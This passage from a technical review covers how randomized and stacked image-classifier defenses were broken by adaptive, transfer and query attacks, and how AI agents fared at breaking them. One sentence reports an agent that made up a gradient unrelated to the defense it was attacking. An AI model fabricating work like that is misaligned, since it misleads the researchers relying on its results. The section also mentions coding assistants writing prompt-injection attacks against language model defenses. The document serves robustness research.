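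The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. For 97% of images, it also made the classifier give a randomly chosen target label in at least nine runs out of ten.

The same note covers a defense with neither randomness nor a missing derivative, a trained network that denoises the image before classification. Plain projected gradient descent through the whole system reduced its accuracy to 0% and produced the target label every time. At this limit, the two obstacles together gave Pixel Deflection an advantage of three percentage points against targeted attacks, and some of that may come from the stricter count.

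### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Pixel Deflection has only a few steps. In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed a defense with many more, the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). For each prediction, BaRT draws several transformations from a large collection and applies them in random order, each with a random strength. The collection includes added noise, blurring, color changes, JPEG compression and cropping. Raff and colleagues reported that BaRT was 24 times as accurate under attack as adversarial training.

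Raff's group had tested BaRT using BPDA, with a small neural network trained to imitate each transformation. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner checked whether those imitations gave useful gradients. Raff's group couldn't release its code or trained models, so Sitawarin's group rebuilt the defense and tested it on the ten-class Imagenette collection, with perturbations limited to 16/255. Every attack took 40 steps and averaged over random draws. The table gives accuracy in percent.

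| Gradient the attacker used | BaRT with 26 transformations | BaRT with only the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Learned imitations | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity function for every step | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact where available, learned imitations elsewhere | 25.2 | 26.1 |

An attacker who pretended that the transformations did nothing was more successful than one who had trained a network to imitate each of them. In these networks, each output pixel could depend only on input pixels up to 11 places away, so they could not learn to imitate a crop, which moves pixels much further. The networks had also been trained on unaltered photographs, but during an attack most of them received images that other transformations had already altered. Because the gradient passes through every transformation in the draw, a single bad imitation could spoil the whole gradient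 estimate.

The last row of the table is the most direct evidence on stacking. Once the attacker used the best gradients available, the defense with five extra non-differentiable transformations was no more accurate than the defense without them. The extra transformations had only made the original test harder to carry out properly.

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest defense they could of this type. They used 33 differentiable transformations and an automated search to set how often and how strongly to apply each one. They tested the defense against the ordinary EOT attack, a new attack of their own, and AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks. They added averaging over draws to AutoAttack.

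| Attack | Imagenette, limit 16/255 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Ordinary EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

All the transformations here had exact gradients, so the difference between 71% and 6% comes entirely from how the attacks handled randomness. The new attack made three changes:

1. Ordinary EOT computes a loss for each random draw and averages the losses. The new attack averages the logits first, then computes how far the best wrong label leads the correct one. This gave gradients that varied less from one sample to the next.
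2. The network is built from blocks, with connections that carry the signal around each block. The new attack halves the part of the gradient that comes through the blocks, a trick that other researchers had developed to help perturbations transfer between networks.
3. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attacker keeps several running averages of past gradients, some with longer memories than others, and follows their mean.

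The running averages alone brought accuracy down to 23%. The first two changes alone brought it down to 51%, and all three together brought it down to 6%. Gao and colleagues broke random resizing and padding with a much simpler attack that used one draw per step. Stacking more obstacles did make the attack harder, but one research group succeeded and published its code, which later attackers can build on.

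The defense held up better on CIFAR-10, keeping about 30% accuracy under attack, compared with 0% for an undefended network. An attack gives only an upper limit on accuracy, and the Imagenette results show how misleading such limits can be. But on CIFAR-10 the new attack improved on ordinary EOT by only four points, which suggests that there was less room to lower accuracy further. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that the protection is substantial. However, the defense reduced accuracy on clean images by 14 points, and adversarial training protected better with about the same reduction.

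The Imagenette figures are worrying for anyone deciding whether to trust a defense. A defender who tested the system with AutoAttack would have concluded that it was 85% accurate under attack, and one who used the usual attack for randomized defenses would have concluded 71%. Each added transformation made the tests that defenders normally run less effective, but did much less to hinder an attacker willing to spend time on this one system.

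### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) stacks a different set of components. The defense makes copies of an image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4. It adds noise and random shifts in position, contrast and color, then gives all the copies to one network at once. Extra classifiers make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car may leave the predictions from earlier layers unchanged.

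A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It first rescales the scores twice so that no single layer or label dominates. Then, for each label, it takes a lower-ranked score, such as the third highest, rather than the highest or the average. Suppose five layers score "car" at −0.1, −0.4, −0.9, −1.5 and −3.0. The third-highest score is −0.9, and small changes to the other four don't affect it. If the attacker raises −0.9 above −0.4, the −0.4 from a different layer becomes the third-highest score. The attacker's gradient therefore keeps switching from layer to layer, whereas an average would let the attacker push on all five at once.

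Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their network's accuracy under AutoAttack, at a limit of 8/255, was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Adding some adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%. They also showed that attacks on the network produced changes that people could recognize, such as catlike features when the target was "cat", and took this as a sign of robustness.

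Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) soon claimed, in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, to have cut accuracy to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Those figures were wrong because the attack ran in stages and its code measured the limit at each stage from the previous stage's output, so perturbations could grow to ten times the allowed size. Fort found the bug. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) published the corrected evaluation in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, which also includes results from a second team that had been attacking the defense independently. The corrected evaluation used models trained with the released code, without adversarial training, and 100 test images from each dataset.

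| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of both teams' attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

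The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from computing perturbations on a version of the defense that averaged its layers instead of using CrossMax, then applying them to the full defense. Leaving a defense's own step out of the forward pass had made attacks on thermometer encoding and PixelDefend much worse, but it helped here. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks aimed directly at the full defense had trouble making progress, and the averaged version was evidently close enough for its perturbations to carry over.

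The defense was still somewhat robust, since 14% on CIFAR-100 is well above chance. But this was far below the claimed 48%, and the recognizable perturbations had not been a reliable sign of robustness. ME-Net had also produced interpretable gradients without being very robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hadn't released the models that included adversarial training, so this evaluation didn't test the claims of 78% and 51%.

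### Better tests

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had tested their defense with AutoAttack, a respected set of attacks used by RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses. One of the attacks uses no gradients. But AutoAttack's designers built it for classifiers that always give the same answer to the same image. Each attack normally stops at the first mistake, which makes sense for a fixed classifier. A random classifier may make that mistake by chance, so the attacker would do better to continue until most random draws produce an error.

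Testing the attack itself can expose such problems. In a test devised by Zimmermann and colleagues, the tester replaces the network's last layer and retrains it so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example close by. The tester then runs the same attack that the defender used, and any failure to find an adversarial example must be due to the attack. When Zhang and colleagues applied this test to the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the attack passed only 60% of the time.

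Their own bug shows that attacks need checking too. They now recommend saving the finished adversarial images to disk and having a separate program measure the perturbations and run the defense. Sitawarin and colleagues say that anyone proposing a defense made of random transformations should use only differentiable ones and test the defense with the transformations' exact gradients. That would rule out quilting, and probably total variation minimization as Guo and colleagues ran it, but random resizing and padding would still be allowed.

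A defense still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that a convincing evaluation must include strong adaptive attacks, and that tests of language model defenses have fallen below the standard of image research a decade earlier. Its attacks fully or substantially broke 12 well-known language model defenses.

### Leaving the attack to an AI agent

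Designing an attack for each new defense takes expert time, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) collected published defenses with their original code and asked AI agents to break them. They counted a defense as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its accuracy on clean images. Their best group of agents broke 87% of a set of simplified defenses written as teaching exercises, but only 37% of the real ones. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real ones.

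A preprint from March 2025, which tested earlier models, records where the agents got stuck. Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four steps and counted how many of 51 real implementations an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through:

| Step | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and get a prediction | 31 |
| Make the whole calculation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful one-step attack | 13 |
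| Carry out a successful many-step attack | 11 |

The obstacles from 2017 caused much of the agents' difficulty. When an agent could run a defense but couldn't differentiate it, the cause was almost always a component with no straightforward derivative. In one case, the agent made up a gradient unrelated to the defense. Some agents gave up on random defenses at the first step because two runs gave slightly different outputs, which they took to mean their code was wrong. The best agent attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere lowered its accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.7%.

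For now, a failed automated attack is weak evidence that a defense works. The attack may have failed only because the defense's code was old. The agents broke none of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the TensorFlow library. These results also describe models from 2025 or before, and newer ones may do much better. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants read the code of three defenses against prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a language model will read) and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50 to 60%.

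### When a second component helps

Combining defenses can help if one component changes which images the classifier gets wrong. Adversarial training does this by adjusting the network's weights until the attacks used in training stop working. Stronger attacks have broken the other defenses that lack a proof of robustness, and Zhang and colleagues call adversarial training the notable exception.

Sitawarin and colleagues tested whether adversarial training and random transformations work better together. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the same limits as before.

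| Defense | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Random transformations | 89.0 | 6.3 | 81.1 | 29.9 |
| Adversarial training | 78.3 | 37.1 | 81.9 | 45.3 |
| Both | 88.8 | 8.7 | 80.7 | 41.3 |

Combining random transformations with adversarial training worked clearly better than random transformations alone on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on Imagenette. But on both datasets, the combination was less accurate under attack than adversarial training alone. A fair test of stacking needs to include each component by itself, because comparing the combination only with random transformations could make stacking look like a success.

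According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training scales poorly to large models, protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training, and lowers accuracy on clean images. On Imagenette, it lowered clean accuracy by 17 points, while the combination lowered it by fewer than seven. The combination lost less mostly because its adversarial training had so little effect.

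It had so little effect because the defender also needs good gradients, to produce strong attacks for training. Ten steps per image are enough for an ordinary network, but Sitawarin and colleagues' best attack on the random transformations was still improving after a thousand. They could run only 50 per image during training, so the network mostly learned to resist weak attacks. They think a thousand steps might have worked, but they couldn't try it because it would have taken a hundred times the usual computation.

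## Do these defenses help against an attacker who knows less?

Athalye and colleagues reduced these defenses to 0% accuracy using the classifier's weights and, for quilting, the patch database. Someone who uploads photographs to a website that labels them usually has neither. Three weaker attackers are relevant here:

| Attacker | Has | Can compute | Can't compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Another network trained on similar images | Exact gradients on that network | Anything about the defended system, including whether an attempt worked |
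| Query | The defended system's answers: probabilities (score-based) or just the label (label-only) | Estimates of which changes raise the loss | The classifier's gradient by backpropagation |
| No database | The quilting method and the network's weights, but not the patches | Gradients using a database of the attacker's own | The exact image that the classifier will receive |

In cryptography, a system that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one who knows less. *Beware the Black-Box* points out that this doesn't hold for tests of classifiers, because a white-box attack can fail for lack of a usable gradient, which a black-box attack doesn't need. White-box attacks did succeed against the defenses of Guo and Xie, so the remaining question is how much that success depended on the extra knowledge.

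### Resizing as an attack

In November 2017, Xie and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples rarely transfer between patterns of resizing and padding, especially if they come from many-step attacks. By March 2018, Xie and colleagues were using the same two operations to make attacks stronger. Their method, input diversity, adds one operation to I-FGSM. At each step, the attacker resizes and pads the current image at random with probability $p$, or leaves it alone, and computes the gradient through whatever was done:

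$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_n + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(T(x_n;p),y)\right)\right\}$$

Here $T$ is the random operation and $\alpha$ is the step size. The attacker draws $T$ once per step, without EOT's averaging, and aims to fool a different network whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Xie and colleagues hypothesize that a perturbation that must also work at other sizes and positions will overfit less to one network and depend more on what networks trained on the same photographs have in common.

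They computed perturbations of up to 15/255 on Inception-v3, with $p=0.5$. Input diversity raised the success rate on Inception-v4 from 14.8% to 35.5% and on a 152-layer ResNet from 8.9% to 21.4%, while success on Inception-v3 stayed at 99.9%. When the attack also used momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step, input diversity raised success on Inception-v4 from 36.6% to 63.9%. Adversarially trained networks were much harder to fool. On the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, input diversity without momentum raised success only from 1.5% to 2.8%, but the rise was larger, from 8.8% to 30.4%, when the attacker computed perturbations on six other networks at once.

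Xie and colleagues also attacked their own entry from the NIPS 2017 competition. The table gives the attacks' success rates, in percent, against that entry and against the same network without the resizing and padding.

| Attack | Network alone | Competition entry |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 96.4 | 35.6 |
| I-FGSM with input diversity | 90.7 | 58.4 |
| Momentum | 95.4 | 45.7 |
| Momentum with input diversity | 92.4 | 69.8 |

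The entry's extra steps cut the success rate of plain I-FGSM by about 61 percentage points, but cut that of the strongest attack by only about 23. The attacker computed perturbations on eight networks, including the one inside the entry, so this wasn't a pure transfer attack. But the gain from input diversity didn't depend entirely on copying the defense's own transformation, since it also raised I-FGSM's success from 30.9% to 48.0% against an entry that used JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming.

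The earlier finding that perturbations rarely survive resizing, including in the one-pixel tests, therefore concerned perturbations computed at a fixed size and position. An attacker who doesn't know about the defense may now use resizing anyway, to fool more networks. *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes the attack as benefiting from the defense. Xie and colleagues didn't test input diversity against total variation minimization or quilting, and Guo's black-box figures for those defenses come from older attacks.

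Resizing can help or hurt the attacker, depending on the network used to compute the perturbations. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) computed perturbations limited to 16/255 on one network and tested them on four others. When the first network was an ordinary one, resizing at every step raised average success from 44.0% to 58.6%. When it was adversarially trained, resizing lowered success from 76.0% to 65.7%. As a candidate mechanism, they propose that resizing distorts every network's gradient somewhat, but only ordinary networks have gradients noisy enough for the benefit of averaging to outweigh the distortion. The effect nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100.

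Someone who tests a defense by transfer, computing perturbations on an adversarially trained network and leaving resizing on, as many attack packages do by default, will overestimate the defense. The four targets did not resize images themselves, though, so it's unclear whether the attack works better with resizing on or off against a defense that does.

### Measuring slopes with noisy answers

A score-based attacker can estimate a gradient by trial and error. The attacker nudges the image by a small amount $\sigma$ in a random direction $u_j$, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and compares the two scores. Averaging over $q$ directions gives

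$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\frac{L(x+\sigma u_j)-L(x-\sigma u_j)}{2\sigma}\,u_j$$

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used this method with $\sigma=0.001$ and $q=100$, which takes 200 queries per step. Its limit of 20,000 queries per image allowed about 100 steps.

Suppose the true slope in some direction is 1, so the two scores should differ by 0.002. If each answer also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference has an error of about 0.014, seven times the difference itself. Repeating the pair of queries 50 times reduces the error to 0.002. Doing this for all 100 directions takes 10,000 queries per step instead of 200, so the budget runs out after two steps. The attacker could instead spend the extra queries on new directions, which averages out the errors just as well, or use larger nudges, which measure the slope less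 locally.

*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) reports that adding noise of this size to a network's outputs blocked finite difference attacks without affecting the network's accuracy. A white-box attacker got past the same noise by averaging over a small number of samples. The noise makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove any of them.

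Random resizing adds noise because it draws a new pattern for each query, so the difference between two answers reflects both the nudge and the change in pattern. Quilting with $K=1$ adds no noise, but a nudge of 0.001 will often leave every patch the same, so both scores are identical and the estimated slope is zero.

### How the defenses did under queries

Dong and colleagues tested random resizing and padding on 1,000 ImageNet images. With no attack, it lowered Inception-v3's accuracy only from 78.0% to 77.0%. Under score-based and label-only attacks, this defense and another randomized one were in most cases more accurate than the other six models, including the adversarially trained ones. Dong and colleagues plotted these attack results as curves without giving exact values.

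The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, for random self-ensemble, a related defense that adds noise inside the network and averages several predictions. NES, SPSA and NATTACK are score-based attacks, and the transfer attack used perturbations from another adversarially trained network.

| Attack | No defense | Random self-ensemble | Adversarial training |
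|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, many steps | 0.0 | 23.5 | 48.3 |
| Transfer, many steps | 70.3 | 60.0 | 70.2 |
| NES | 0.0 | 79.7 | 65.5 |
| SPSA | 0.0 | 78.7 | 61.1 |
| NATTACK | 0.0 | 48.6 | 48.6 |

The random defense did best of the three against NES and SPSA, but its advantage was specific to attacks like these, which estimate gradients from tiny changes to the image. NATTACK, with the same kind of access, reduced its accuracy to the level of adversarial training, and the white-box attack reduced it to half that of adversarial training. Against transferred perturbations, the random defense did worse than no defense, partly because it was already about six points less accurate on clean images.

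*NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that doesn't rely on measuring slopes at a single point. The attacker searches for a distribution of perturbed images, all within the limit, from which a random sample is likely to fool the classifier. At each step, the attacker draws 300 samples, gets their scores, and moves the center of the distribution toward the samples that did best. The samples are spread widely enough to cross many of the jumps between which a tiny nudge has no effect. For ImageNet, the attacker searches over patterns of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges them, so there are 3,072 values to choose instead of 268,203. The enlarged patterns change slowly from pixel to pixel, and total variation minimization tends to let such perturbations through.

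Li and colleagues ran this attack on 13 defenses, including Guo's and Xie's, without tailoring it to any of them. With the standard settings, it defeated most of the defenses and fooled the rest on about 90% of inputs. These settings allow up to 600 steps, or 180,000 queries per image, which is nine times Dong and colleagues' limit. At ten queries a second, 180,000 queries would take five hours. A website that limited each account to a few hundred queries a day would stop this attack, whether or not it also used a random defense.

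### When the system gives only a label

HopSkipJump is an attack that uses only the labels the system returns. The attacker starts from an image that the system gets wrong and moves toward the original photograph, using binary search to find the point where the label changes. The attacker then tests small random changes to the image at that point to work out which direction the boundary faces, moves in that direction, and repeats the process.

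A single wrong answer permanently sends a binary search into the wrong half. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, each search takes about 15 queries. If 5% of answers are wrong, all 15 will be right only 46% of the time. Making each query three times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 90%, but triples the number of queries.

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, used the extra queries more carefully. Their attacker keeps a running estimate of where the boundary is and how noisy the answers are, always chooses the most informative query next, and calculates how many nudges it needs at that noise level. If a fraction $\nu$ of answers is flipped, the number of nudges grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\nu)^2$, so the attacker needs 1.6 times as many at 10% noise as without noise, and 25 times as many at 40%.

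On MNIST, flipping 5% of the labels increased the median size of HopSkipJump's perturbations from 0.006 to 0.022. With three-way voting, the median was 0.007. PopSkipJump kept it at 0.006, using about 35% more queries than HopSkipJump and fewer than half as many as the voting version. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who count random cropping and resizing as random defenses, also tested several published random defenses and report that these added almost no robustness against label-only attacks. PopSkipJump's results fit a 2019 suggestion by Dong and colleagues that stronger query attacks might get around random defenses.

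Attackers can also avoid estimating slopes on the defended system by training a new network on its answers, as in *Beware the Black-Box*. Random errors in individual answers probably matter little, because training averages over thousands of answers. Seven of the nine defenses tested in that paper improved security by less than 25% compared with no defense, including at least two of the four that transform the input at random.

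### An attacker who keeps trying

A random defense gives an attacker another chance each time they submit the same image. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor. If the system classifies an image correctly with probability $p$ on each independent try, it gets all $N$ tries right with probability $p^N$.

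If an adversarial image succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 tries is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Of 1,000 such images, around 100 would succeed on the first try and about 878 within 20 tries. If the defender fixed the random choices once and reused them for every image, about 100 would succeed and the rest would fail however often the attacker resubmitted them.

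The same calculation applies to Xie's results. Carlini-Wagner perturbations from an attacker unaware of the resizing left Inception-v3 with 96.9% accuracy, so 3.1% of tries succeeded. If every image had a 3.1% chance of succeeding on each try, 47% of them would succeed within 20 tries. That figure is an upper limit because the chance may vary between images. If a few images nearly always succeed and the rest never do, retrying gains almost nothing.

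Lucas and colleagues tested randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10, not resizing, total variation minimization or quilting. Against an attacker who retries, randomized smoothing was always less robust than a version with fixed noise, even when each prediction combined 100 noisy copies. Combining many copies reduces the attacker's gain from retrying but doesn't remove it.

Sharad and colleagues exclude this attacker from their formal model of an attack. The model allows only one adversarial version of each photograph, because otherwise someone could succeed just by submitting trivially altered copies. This limit makes sense for measuring a success rate, but a real website has no such limit unless its operator adds one. Storing past images and repeating the old answers wouldn't be enough to enforce it, because changing one pixel by 1/255 makes the image count as new.

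Fixing the random choices can also weaken a defense. When Lucas and colleagues attacked a diffusion-based defense, it was 88% accurate with fresh noise each time, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 83% with two patterns used in turn. Three patterns matched the fully random version. Rotating among three patterns would therefore keep the measured robustness while giving a persistent attacker only three different chances per image.

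*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) argues the opposite. It proves, within its model, that for any deterministic classifier there is a random one that does better against the worst attack. In its example, adversarial training reduces the number of successful attacks from 8 to 7, while choosing at random between two classifiers reduces the average to 6.5. But six of the attacks on the random system succeed half the time. If an attacker can try each of those six twice, each succeeds with probability 0.75, which raises the average to at least 8, no better than no defense. The two papers disagree mainly about whether the attacker gets one attempt or many. A random defense might make sense at a border checkpoint, where a failed attempt has consequences, but it's a poor choice for an upload form, where an attacker can keep trying.

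### A secret patch database

The defenders suggested that quilting is stronger against an attacker who lacks full details of the process. If so, the patch database is the obvious thing to hide. A defender could publish the method and the network's weights and keep only the million patches secret.

The quilting database could serve as the secret key that Kerckhoffs's principle allows, since the defender can choose the patches at random and replace them after a leak. But a good key must also make a wrong guess useless, and a database might not. ImageNet's photographs are public, so an attacker can collect a million patches from the same source. An even brightening of a plain gray area would probably survive quilting with either the attacker's database or the defender's, though the results would differ more for textured patches.

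The attacker can also treat the unknown database as another random draw and use EOT over many databases to look for a perturbation that works with most of them. The huge number of possible databases is no more reassuring than the number of possible masks was for total variation minimization.

An experiment could settle this. The tester would build several dozen databases from the same photographs, set one aside as the secret, and run three attacks on the same images at the same limit:

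- **With the secret database.** Accuracy should fall to about 0%. If it doesn't, the attack is too weak for the other results to mean anything.
- **With one other database.** This shows how well a perturbation carries over from a single wrong guess.
- **Averaged over all the other databases.** This is the attack that a well-prepared opponent would use.

If the averaged attack also brings accuracy close to 0%, keeping the patch database secret doesn't protect the system. If accuracy stays high as the attacker uses more databases and steps, secrecy does protect it.

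The attacker in this experiment should also be allowed queries. Sharad and colleagues note that queries add nothing for a white-box attacker, who can run the whole classifier privately. An attacker without the patches can't do this, so each answer provides new information. With $K=1$ and a fixed database, the answers are also free of noise. An attack such as HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted labels, needs neither the patches nor the weights.

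A defender who wants to replace a leaked database without retraining needs a network that classifies clean images correctly whichever database is used to rebuild them. By Gao and colleagues' invariance argument, a perturbation made with the attacker's own patches may then also work against the defender's patches. Otherwise, the defender has to quilt the training photographs again and retrain the network for each new database.
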